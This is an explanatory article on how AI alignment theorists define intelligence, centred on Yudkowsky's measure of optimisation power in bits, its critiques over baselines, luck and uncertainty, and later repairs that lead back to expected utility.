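# Defining intelligence in AI alignment: optimisation power and the question of omniscience

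## What alignment theorists want from a definition of intelligence

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Alignment theorists usually define intelligence by what it accomplishes, so an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can steer events towards the outcomes it prefers. The definition applies equally to a person, a chess program and a company, regardless of how they work internally. Much of its present form comes from two bodies of work from 2007 and 2008. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of machine intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a different measure in a series of essays.

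Arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous rely on this way of defining intelligence, and critics have complained that they greatly overstate what intelligence can do. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, objects to the image of an AI "with God-like omniscience and omnipotence". He argues that people who fear such a machine have confused it with Laplace's demon, a mythical being that knows the location and momentum of every particle and calculates the whole future from them, whereas real systems have to gather knowledge one domain at a time, as events unfold. Yet Pinker's own definition of intelligence, "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", is close to the one his opponents use. They disagree about whether an agent must know everything to steer outcomes well or only has to do better than others. The answer may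 depend on the definition, and some arguments about AI may require more than others.

### Agents, outcomes and preferences

An *agent* is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and those surroundings are its *environment*. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook gives people, robots and programs as examples. A person perceives with eyes and acts with hands, a robot uses cameras and motors, and a program receives keystrokes and writes files. If a woman is travelling across town to a job interview, she is the agent, and the streets, the trains and the employer are part of her environment.

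The *outcome space* is the set of all the ways things could turn out. For a woman travelling to an interview, there might be three: she arrives on time, she arrives ten minutes late, or she misses the interview. Her *preference ordering* ranks these outcomes from best to worst, but not by how much she prefers one to another.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, which shows how much she prefers one outcome to another. If she values arriving on time at 10, arriving late at 6 and missing the interview at 0, she can use these numbers to choose between the train and the bus. The train has a 90% chance of getting her there on time and a 10% chance of breaking down, in which case she misses the interview. The bus will certainly get her there ten minutes late. The *expected utility* of a choice is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.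 This is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for the train and 6 for the bus, so she should take the train. But if the employer is relaxed about lateness and she values arriving late at 9.5, she should take the bus, even though her preference ordering has not changed.

The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If an agent adds 3 to all her utilities, or multiplies them all by 5, her choices stay the same. This makes two agents hard to compare, because her 9 and another agent's 6 are not in the same unit.

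A *policy* is a rule that tells an agent what to do after any history of observations and actions. Hers might be to take the train if the departure board shows it running, and otherwise to call a taxi, then phone the employer if no taxi comes within five minutes. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before seeing evidence, such as the 10% she gave to a breakdown before she looked at the board. A *bit* here is a unit of improbability. Correctly calling one fair coin toss is worth one bit, and correctly calling three in a row, which has a one-in-eight chance, is worth three. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky measures an agent's achievements in bits.

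### Why not human-likeness or IQ

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute measure of intelligence because IQ only ranks people against one another. They accept that standard intelligence tests are among the most stable in psychology and predict academic performance well. Testers originally divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern testers fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Both methods compare a person with other people, which doesn't suit machines, because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes whenever the technology does.

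The content of IQ tests also suits machines poorly, since some include remembering digits and doing sums, which are trivial for a computer. Tests can also mislead when used on animals. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a tester who relies on visual problems may underrate them. Experimenters also cannot tell a rat what the goal is, so they guide it with food. When it fails, they cannot be sure whether the problem was too hard or the rat never found out what the problem was.

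For reasons like these, theorists came to define intelligence by performance. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) defines it by results that an outsider can measure, and leaves open whether consciousness, brute-force calculation or something else produces them. The essay follows the engineer James Albus in requiring a definition to cover everything from an insect to an Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares "intelligence" with "engine". A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but all of them turn other forms of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts short-term share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers a board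 towards checkmate, though neither is built like a brain.

The idea that intelligence involves goals was not new. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Yudkowsky dismissed the first 53 as "mere black boxes containing human parts", because they explain intelligence in terms of reasoning, judgement or imagination, which need explaining just as much. This is a little harsh on the psychologists. Robert Sternberg, for one, defined intelligence as a person's "skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain" within a culture, which puts the agent's own goals at the centre.

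Still, goals dominate only in the AI researchers' part of the list, where ten of the 18 definitions mention goals or ends. An eleventh, by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, defines intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in a search space that looks immense beforehand. Legg and Hutter distilled the collection into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then turned into a formula.

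A few of the 18 also address ignorance. Ricardo Gudwin wants a system to maximise its chance of success "even if full knowledge of the situation is not available". David Poole and his co-authors ask for appropriate choices given limited perception and finite computation. Pei Wang goes furthest, defining intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter's phrase contains no such clause, so whoever formalises it has to decide how much the agent knows. The phrase itself does not require omniscience.

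### Yudkowsky's criteria

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, written during an argument with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) set out what he thought a good definition should do. He illustrated several of his requirements with examples from flight.

A definition of intelligence should separate form from function. The Turing test doesn't separate them, because a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Yudkowsky remarks that anything indistinguishable from a bird can certainly fly, but knowing this doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. A definition should also be quantitative. An engineer needs a figure for lift, not just whether the design got off the ground, to work out how far it falls short. And a definition should not be specific to humans. If the Wright brothers had used a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon, they would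 have measured wingspan and manoeuvrability in the air.

The hardest requirement to meet is that a definition should let people compare agents with different goals. Average utility can't serve as the score, because its zero and unit are arbitrary. The 2025 supplement illustrates the problem with Alice, who likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob, who has the opposite tastes. A pineapple pizza on the table is evidence of Alice's incompetence or of Bob's skill, so an observer has to know what each of them wanted. Yudkowsky adds that an observer often will not know, and should be able to recognise intelligence without first assuming a goal. He suggests using a prior over possible utility functions that gives very little probability to contrived ones, such as the hypothesis that a lottery "wanted" the six numbers it produced.

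He also wants the definition to cover creative shortcuts. A chess rating measures skill within the rules, but outside a tournament, grabbing the opponent's queen off the board is an effective move, and a definition limited to legal chess would miss it. As a check, the definition should give a high score to something that can design and build on an astronomical scale, and a low score to something that could not build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

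These demands conflict. Yudkowsky would also like a practical test, but that would need a fixed task and a known goal. He wants a definition that works without either, so he gives up the test. Although he wanted the equivalent of a figure for lift, he concedes that people can only approximately measure an agent's optimisation of a real-world problem, just as they can only approximately compute the expected utility of a real-world decision.

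Alignment theorists disagree about whether they need such precision. Stuart Russell, the co-author of the AI textbook, holds that the field needs a notion of intelligence exact enough for general results to build on one another. MIRI's essay in effect disagrees, pointing out that engineers never defined "self-driving car" precisely and that this did not slow them down. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another part of the book's supplement, observes that a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry, and recommends treating "intelligence" as a label for a set of capabilities that nobody yet understands well. A label may be enough to warn people, but finding out whether a definition presupposes an all-knowing agent requires something more exact, because a label has no stated assumptions to examine.

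### Three meanings of "all-knowing"

Calling a machine all-knowing could mean that it knows every fact, that it knows every consequence of its beliefs, or that it never chooses wrongly.

*Omniscience* is knowledge of every fact about the world, including what will happen. Russell and Norvig distinguish it from rationality with the example of a pedestrian who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées. There is no traffic, so he starts to cross, and a cargo door falls from an airliner and kills him. An omniscient agent would have stayed on the pavement. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that maximises its expected performance given its prior knowledge and what it has perceived so far, so the pedestrian acted rationally. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking is irrational by this definition, even if he saw no lorry, because he could have looked first and doing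 so would have raised his expected performance.

*Logical omniscience* is knowing every logical and mathematical consequence of what one already believes, without having to work them out. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, has traditionally assumed that agents have it. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) object in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that this assumption gives agents abilities that are not physically realisable.

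*Optimality* means always choosing the best possible action, so it concerns conduct more than knowledge. "Best" is ambiguous, because an action can be the best choice on the agent's evidence and still turn out terribly, as crossing the street did for the pedestrian. The perfectly rational "economic man" of economic theory has all of these properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him as having complete information about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve the optimisation problem that remains.

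Chess shows that having all the facts is different from knowing what follows from them. A player who knows the rules and can see the board has all the information about the position, but she does not know whether White can force a win from the start, even though this follows from the rules alone. In *Belief and Incompleteness*, Konolige imagines two programs about to begin a game. One points out that the other knows the rules and so must know whether White has a forced win. The other agrees, and they decide there is no reason to play. The conclusion is absurd because no foreseeable computer could search the entire tree of possible games. More facts would not necessarily help. A player given a list of her opponent's replies in every position would still have to work out which sequence of moves wins.

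The gap also appears in smaller searches. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes making a chess move without realising that it allowed an easy checkmate. A player in that situation has all the necessary information but has not put it together in a form that could guide the choice.

A poker player who worked out every consequence of the rules and the visible cards would still not know the opponent's hand, so they could make the best available bet and lose. Optimal play also sometimes requires very little knowledge. A child who has memorised the right replies at noughts and crosses will never lose, even without working out the consequences of any move.

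Doing better than someone else is a much weaker achievement. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", in front of an onlooker too weak at chess to tell their levels apart. The onlooker would guess the same move for either man, but can still reasonably expect Kasparov to win. To win, Kasparov has to find better moves than Mr. G often enough, but he doesn't have to find the best moves or know whether he has.

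Writers use "superintelligence" for both the modest idea and the ambitious one. MIRI uses it for AI that "substantially surpasses humans" in all capacities. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson use it for something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, limited only by the laws of physics, and ask what even that could not predict. A reader commented that their post merged the question of whether a superintelligence would be omniscient with the question of whether there is much *headroom*, meaning distance between the best human performance and the best possible. The reader thought there was ample headroom but that omniscience was impossible. As an example, the reader described a future AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed, and would still be ignorant of many things.

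## Measuring optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky measures how well an agent has steered events by how improbable an outcome at least as good for the agent would have been if it had not acted. He calls this measure *optimisation power*. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, introduced the idea with a Toyota Corolla. The car consists of roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would give a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that would are worse than a Corolla from a driver's point of view. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for instance, would nearly always leave the car without air conditioning. A few arrangements would be faster, safer or more fuel-efficient, so the Corolla is not optimal. But its designers had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that work at least as well, and optimisation power depends on how small that fraction is. An agent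 can therefore score very highly without finding the best option or knowing what it is.

### From a ranking to a number

The calculation needs the agent's preference ordering and some way of measuring the size of the outcome space. First rank the outcomes from worst to best. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one, and divide by the total. Finally take the base-2 logarithm of this fraction and reverse its sign. For an outcome x:

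OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight outcomes. If the agent achieves the best, one outcome in eight is at least as good, so it scores 3 bits, because 8 = 2³. If it achieves the second best, two in eight, or a quarter, are at least as good, so it scores 2 bits. If it achieves the fourth best, half are at least as good, so it scores 1 bit.

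| Outcome achieved | Share at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third best | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth best | 4/8 | 1 |
| Fifth best | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth best | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh best | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. A one-in-a-million result is worth about 20 bits, and many achievements are far less likely. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to match a Shakespeare play. Alex Altair has tried to build a general theory of optimisation on this measure. His *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) explains that each additional bit halves the probability of doing as well or better.

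Counting works if all the outcomes were equally likely to begin with, which is rarely true. A more general version uses a *default distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent did not act. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, write p for this distribution and add up the default probabilities of everything at least as good as the outcome achieved:

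OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y at least as good as x

If the best of the eight outcomes would have happened half the time anyway, an agent that brings it about scores 1 bit instead of 3. When all the outcomes are equally likely by default, both formulas give the same answer.

Scores from independent tasks add up. An agent that lands in the top quarter on one task (2 bits) and the top eighth on another (3 bits) has hit a joint target of 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is worth 5 bits. This is exact only if a pair of results must be at least as good on both tasks to count as at least as good overall. Suppose each task has eight equally likely outcomes, which makes 64 pairs, and the agent gets the second-best outcome on task A and the best on task B. Only two pairs are at least as good on both tasks, and 2/64 is 1/32. But if the agent values the best on A and the second best on B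 equally, that pair also counts, and the score falls to about 4.4 bits. The drop is larger in one of Altair's examples, where an agent tosses three coins and wants as many heads as possible. Three heads are worth 3 bits, but two heads are worth only 1 rather than 2, because half of all sequences of three tosses contain at least two heads.

Only the worst of the eight outcomes scores zero, so even an agent that picks among them at random averages about 1.1 bits. Altair thinks an average state ought to score zero and the worst state less than zero. He suggests using the difference between two states, as people do with voltages. Moving from the fourth-best outcome to the second-best is then worth 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and moving back is worth −1 bit.

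### Surprise, short descriptions and entropy

Yudkowsky takes the score to measure how surprising such a good result would be to an observer if there were no optimisers around, so he treats a high score as strong evidence of an optimiser.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* thought this repeated a familiar mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing interesting is going on. Suppose an observer knows that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and then sees a 10-bit outcome. Without an optimiser, there was only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing that well, but the outcome is still evidence against an optimiser, which would have done far better. The observer should compare the probability of this particular outcome if an optimiser is present with its probability if none is. The commenter is right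 about detection, but the score can still be used to measure what a known agent has achieved.

Another of Yudkowsky's tests for detecting optimisers handles this case better. It considers a message that describes everything that happens. The message may begin by stating what some mind wants and how powerful it is. If this statement shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length, it is worth calling the mind an optimiser. Stating that the mind is a 100-bit optimiser would make a 10-bit result take longer to describe, so that result would count against the statement.

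The test also rules out invented goals. Suppose 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence. One could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, which would give the mind a score of 30 bits. But specifying the sequence takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so the claim doesn't shorten the description. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is already a short and complete description, and adding that the coin wants heads only makes it longer.

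Describing a process in terms of goals is most useful when its outcome is easier to predict than its steps, as it was for the onlooker who expected Kasparov to beat Mr. G. By contrast, one normally has to work out every collision in a billiards shot to predict where the balls will stop.

This makes optimisation partly dependent on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a person mechanically, from the workings of the brain, without mentioning what the person wants. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, makes a similar argument about agency in general. He holds that attributing properties such as memory to a system is a form of compression, which people choose because it helps them predict. An all-knowing observer might therefore have no use for the concept of an optimiser, even in a world full of people pursuing their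 goals.

The measure is also linked to entropy, which in physics is roughly the number of bits missing from one's knowledge of a system's exact state. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to the "saved" position removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit has to go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat flying off into space. Total entropy has not fallen, but people care about the switch and not the photon, so relative to their preferences the world is one bit more orderly. Forcing the switch also counts as one bit of optimisation power, since it secures the better of two equally likely outcomes. Yudkowsky argues that the second law would make optimisation impossible if people's preferences did not separate the things they care about from everything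 else.

Optimisation power stops behaving like entropy when the agent leaves the result to chance. The entropy of a fifty-fifty mixture of two distinct states is the average of their entropies, plus one bit for not knowing which state is the real one. If optimisation power followed this rule, a coin toss between the best of the eight outcomes (3 bits) and the fourth best (1 bit) would score 2 + 1 = 3 bits, the same as getting the best outcome for certain.

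### Does the score measure ability?

Suppose a program has to print a whole number, and smaller numbers are ranked as better. It prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outputs and the program scores about 33 bits. With room for twenty digits, it scores about 66. The score doubles because there are more worse outputs the program could have printed, even though the program is the same and the task is no harder. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score seemed to depend mainly on the size of the problem, and asked why Yudkowsky called it a "power".

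A default distribution solves part of this problem. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader proposed a list of outcomes that begins with the laws of physics holding and continues with a huge number of ways of breaking them. If we only count outcomes, anything that "prefers" the laws to hold is a very strong optimiser. But because the laws would hold anyway, a sensible default distribution gives it a score of almost zero. A default distribution does not fix the printer example. If the printer would print random digits when left alone, a longer printout makes 0 less likely by default, so the score still doubles.

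Another commenter asked Yudkowsky to compare two landscapes of the same size, in which an agent wants to stand as high as possible. One has a single hill, so the agent can reach the top just by walking upwards. The other has many hills, and the agent can easily get stuck on a low one. Reaching the highest point earns the same score in both. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which he was not trying to measure, and that effort depends on who is searching, because a problem that one mind can solve with a short program may be one that another can't solve at all.

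Readers of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, objected that optimisation power doesn't show how sophisticated an agent's methods are. They compared two tasks. One is to subtract one number from another. The other is to find values that make a complicated logical formula true, a notoriously hard kind of problem. The numbers and the formula can be chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either task. A pocket calculator can then score as highly as a machine that could solve any such logic problem. The objection is correct, and Yudkowsky's partial remedy is to divide optimisation power by the resources the agent used.

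Armstrong's own worry was that an AI might produce a solution that was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only very slightly better. He didn't think anyone need fear such an AI. One reply was that the universe doesn't allow much improvement in such a case, and that a measure ought to reflect this. Another reader imagined an agent trying to maximise its chance of success when half of all its options give it a chance of at least 99%. One bit is enough to find one of those options, and a hundred further bits can add at most one percentage point. These replies explain how an agent can score highly while gaining very little, but they also confirm Armstrong's point. Bits measure how rare a result is, so working out how much an agent gained also requires knowing how much better the rare results are.

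A foolish king will usually score higher than a brilliant peasant, because his army and treasury let him get more of what he wants. When Yudkowsky published the measure, Hanson made the general point that wealth and power also let people reach goals that would otherwise be unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that he did not directly equate intelligence with raw optimisation power. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one defence was that the score belongs to a particular system in its setting, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an abstract algorithm.

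On that understanding, the king's high score is correct, because he has more influence over what happens. Someone worried about a crude search program spread across the internet should care about what it can do there, even if a better program is running on one old computer. But because the score depends on circumstances, it is a poor guide to what would happen if they changed. The peasant might do very well with an army, but a score earned without one gives little idea how well.

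### When the outcome is uncertain

So far each agent has achieved a definite outcome, but most actions only make some outcomes more likely than others. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) compares two agents. The bold agent has a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the third best. The cautious agent has a 99% chance of the second best and a 1% chance of the fourth best. A preference ordering alone doesn't determine which agent has done better.

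The obvious solution is to average the scores, but this ignores how much better one outcome is than another. With eight equally likely outcomes, the bold agent averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.42, or about 2.2 bits, and the cautious agent averages 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99 bits. If the two best outcomes are almost equally good and the others are disasters, nearly anyone would rather be in the cautious agent's position. If the best outcome is wonderful and the others are all much the same, the bold agent is better off. The bold agent has the higher average in both cases, because the outcomes are in the same order and so have the same scores.

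Treating each gamble as an outcome in its own right can give absurd scores, because there are infinitely many possible gambles on eight outcomes. If the default probability is spread evenly over all of them, the certainty of getting the best outcome has a default probability of zero, so its score is infinite. Averaging then gives an infinite score even to an action that almost always leads to the worst outcome but has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the best.

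A defender can reply that nobody is ever completely certain of an outcome, and that this averaging is unnecessary. One can instead rank the gambles by expected utility and ask what share of them are at least as good as the one the agent obtained. This works, but it requires a utility function. Yudkowsky accepted that requirement in *Optimization*, where he wrote that judging a mind by probabilistic outcomes takes more than a preference ranking. Altair prefers to keep the ranking and limit what the measure is used for. He thinks an agent needs utilities to choose between gambles, but an observer does not need them to measure how far the world has moved up an ordering.

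### The world without the agent

Every score depends on the default distribution, and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called finding the right one "the entire problem". Altair illustrates the difficulty with a rocket that carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth. By default, the samples might be equally likely to end up anywhere in a region of space that contains both planets. An observer who knows how much fuel the rocket has might consider only outcomes that release that amount of energy. A better-informed observer might consider only orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. The more the observer assumes, the less surprising it is that the samples reach Earth. Altair concludes that there isn't always a clear, objective baseline, and that the choice depends on what the observer wants to measure against.

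People also apply baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that humans disregard any solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it, because their minds produce it without apparent effort. In 2008 he thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress. The programs of the time had achieved a great deal compared with random noise, but critics compared them with what any person could do without trying.

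A natural way to choose a baseline is to replace the agent with one that does nothing. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes putting this inactive agent in the same environment, assigning probabilities to the starting conditions, and calculating how likely each state is at each later time. A reply in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it.

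The score depends on someone's beliefs about the room without the robot. Learning how the robot works doesn't change those beliefs, and becoming surer that the room would otherwise stay untidy *raises* the score. The robot example was an answer to readers who found it strange for the score to depend on beliefs. They argued that a tidy room wouldn't surprise an owner who knew exactly how the robot worked, and that nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. People who dislike reasoning about imaginary worlds could instead run a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only once.

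This reply is sound as far as it goes, but the measure stops working as a scale for an observer who really is omniscient. That observer would know exactly how the room would turn out without the robot, and would give that outcome a default probability of 1. If the robot did any better, the probability of doing so well by default would be zero and the robot's score would be infinite. If it did no better, its score would be zero. Scores in between are possible only when the default distribution includes some uncertainty, so this version of the measure does not require omniscience and is useful only to an observer who lacks it.

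It is also unclear what counts as the same outcome with and without the agent. A complete description of the tidy room would include the robot standing in the corner, so that exact outcome could never have occurred without the robot. Comparing the two cases therefore requires deciding which details to ignore, which is easy for a robot and a room but much harder for an agent that has changed most of the world around it.

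When no experiment is possible, the observer has to imagine what would happen without the agent. In one of Yudkowsky's examples of recognising intelligence, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. For a baseline, he could imagine the friend turning at random at every junction. He can't get that baseline from his actual beliefs, because he expects to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns. He would have to ignore the fact that the friend is trying to get there but keep everything else he knows about the car and the streets. To do that, he must already have identified the friend as the agent. A general procedure for constructing baselines might therefore need a built-in way to detect agents, and the measure could then be used only to check agents that someone had already found.

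This is less of an obstacle in everyday cases than it sounds. People judge a friend's competence by imagining how a typical person would have managed in the same situation, and these judgements seem quite meaningful. They compare the friend with other people instead of with an empty world. But they rely on a human sense of what a typical person is, and nobody has shown how to replace that sense with a formula that works for any agent.

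### Luck and what the agent knows

Neither formula includes the agent's knowledge. The score depends only on the result, so an agent can earn it by skill, wealth or accident. For example, a lottery has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) equally likely numbers, and a machine picks the number on each ticket unless the holder chooses one. The default chance of winning is 1 in 2²⁰. A woman who chooses her birthday and wins scores 20 bits, as does a cheat who has fixed the draw and knows which number will come up.

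To separate them, one can score the action instead of the result. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, write pₐ for the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent takes action a, and average the scores of the outcomes:

OP(a) = Σ pₐ(x) × OP(x), summed over all outcomes x

Losing is the worst outcome and scores zero. In a fair draw, choosing a birthday therefore scores an average of 20 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.00002 bits, the same as letting the machine choose. The cheat is certain to win and still scores 20 bits.

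Averaging corrects for luck in how an action turns out, but not for luck in choosing the action. Suppose somebody else had fixed the draw and the winning number happened to be the woman's birthday. Her choice was then bound to win, so the action scores 20 bits even though she didn't know it would win. To detect luck in the choice, an observer would have to watch her play many draws, with a different winning number each time.

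The average also depends on whose probabilities are used. An observer who thinks the draw is fair will give the cheat 0.00002 bits. Yudkowsky noticed this problem in *Optimization*. A mind smarter than the observer may have better probabilities, in which case the observer will underestimate its optimisation power. The main sign of this would be that the mind keeps doing better than the observer expects, as the cheat would by winning week after week. An observer who scores actions therefore needs either accurate probabilities or a long enough record. The agent needs no particular knowledge, and what it does know improves its average only by making good outcomes more likely.

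## Repairing the measure and inferring unknown goals

Averaging bits over an action's possible outcomes distinguishes a lottery cheat from a lucky winner, but it can rank two actions in the wrong order. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote down the averaging formula in 2023, found an example with three outcomes that are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the 3, and another gives an even chance of the 0 or the 4. The guaranteed 3 has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2. But two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the 3, so the action that guarantees it scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. The gamble scores half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits, so an agent with these utilities would choose the action with the lower score.

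The bits don't measure how close the 3 is to the 4. An observer also can't calculate them without knowing the agent's goal, which is often unclear for an animal or a trained neural network. Researchers have proposed repairs for both problems, and most change what the score measures.

### Adding utilities to the score

One obvious repair is to weight outcomes by their utilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the default probability of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with their share of the default expected utility. Utility is measured from the worst outcome, so the choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the result. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome contributes 4/7 of the total, which gives 0.81 bits. The outcomes at least as good as the 3 contribute all of it, so securing the 3 scores 0 bits. The gamble averages 0.40 bits, so it again scores higher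 than securing the 3.

This score also changes when someone adds an outcome that cannot happen. For example, adding a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and a default probability of zero raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. The post says that such an addition could push the score arbitrarily low, but under its own formula the scores move back towards those of the original measure, because utility differences of 3 or 4 hardly matter next to 1,000.

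Altair had tried a different measure in 2012, based on how fast expected utility rises relative to its current size. For the three outcomes, it divides an action's gain in expected utility by the default expected utility. The default is 7/3, so an action that guarantees a utility of 3 gains 2/3 and scores 0.29. But adding 100 to every utility, which changes none of the agent's choices, lowers the score to below 0.01.

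John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utilities to bits through codes. A good code gives common things short descriptions, as Morse code gives E a single dot and Q four symbols. In the best code for a given set of probabilities, an outcome with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to describe. Wentworth showed how to turn any utility function into a set of probabilities in which better outcomes are more probable, so that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length. If a builder wants a house, worlds that contain one get short descriptions, so turning a pile of timber into a house makes the world shorter to describe.

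This doesn't fix a unit of optimisation, even though it measures descriptions in bits. In the simplest version, each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 then give descriptions of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The certain 3 takes 1.64 bits and the gamble averages 2.64, so the certain 3 is better by one bit, which is the difference between their expected utilities. If someone doubles all the utilities, the agent makes the same choices but the difference becomes two bits. Wentworth himself noted that each utility function corresponds to a whole family of codes. His result shows what maximising utility is equivalent to, but the amount of optimisation remains as arbitrary as the scale of the utilities.

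### Why the natural requirements lead back to expected utility

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It compares an action with the default distribution, given a utility function, and should meet six formal requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
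- Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- Choosing at random between two actions scores the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Yudkowsky's measure, with averaging, fails three of them. The example of the certain 3 and the gamble shows that higher expected utility doesn't always mean a higher score. Leaving everything to the default distribution scores 0.72 bits instead of zero. The score can also jump. If the worst outcome's utility rises from 0 to 2.99, the certain 3 still scores 0.58 bits, but at 3 every outcome is at least as good as the certain 3 and the score falls to zero.

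The two authors then proved that any measure meeting all six requirements is expected utility on a new scale. The requirement about random choices makes an action's score an average of the scores of single outcomes, and these averages must rank actions as expected utility does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that two sets of numbers that rank every gamble identically can differ only in their zero and their unit, so the outcome scores must be rescaled utilities. The requirement about unchanged expected utility sets the zero at the default.

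One measure that passes divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. If these are the best and the worst, the certain 3 scores (3 − 7/3) ÷ 4, or 0.17, and the gamble scores −0.08. The order is now correct, but the measure adds nothing to what the expected utilities already showed. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had an informal seventh requirement, that a measure should be interesting, and they took their theorem as moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven. A cleverer choice of unit that depends on both the default and the utilities might still be useful.

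A reader questioned whether the score should follow expected utility. Someone who wants to maximise income might take a menial job, or might successfully rob a person at gunpoint for less money. The robbery seems harder to pull off, yet a score based on expected utility would count it as less optimisation. One author granted that it was reasonable to measure how difficult a result is to achieve instead of how desirable it is. The opposite intuition is that an agent deserves credit only for *useful* optimisation, and a robber who makes little money and doesn't enjoy robbing people hasn't achieved much.

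Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the theory of agents, suggested a measure that takes both difficulty and usefulness into account. It defines disturbance as how far a change moves the probabilities away from the default, regardless of what anyone wants. An action's score is the *smallest* disturbance that would do at least as well in expected utility. If an agent causes a large disturbance to get something that a small one would have achieved, it gets credit only for the small one. When an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance needed to get back to the default level.

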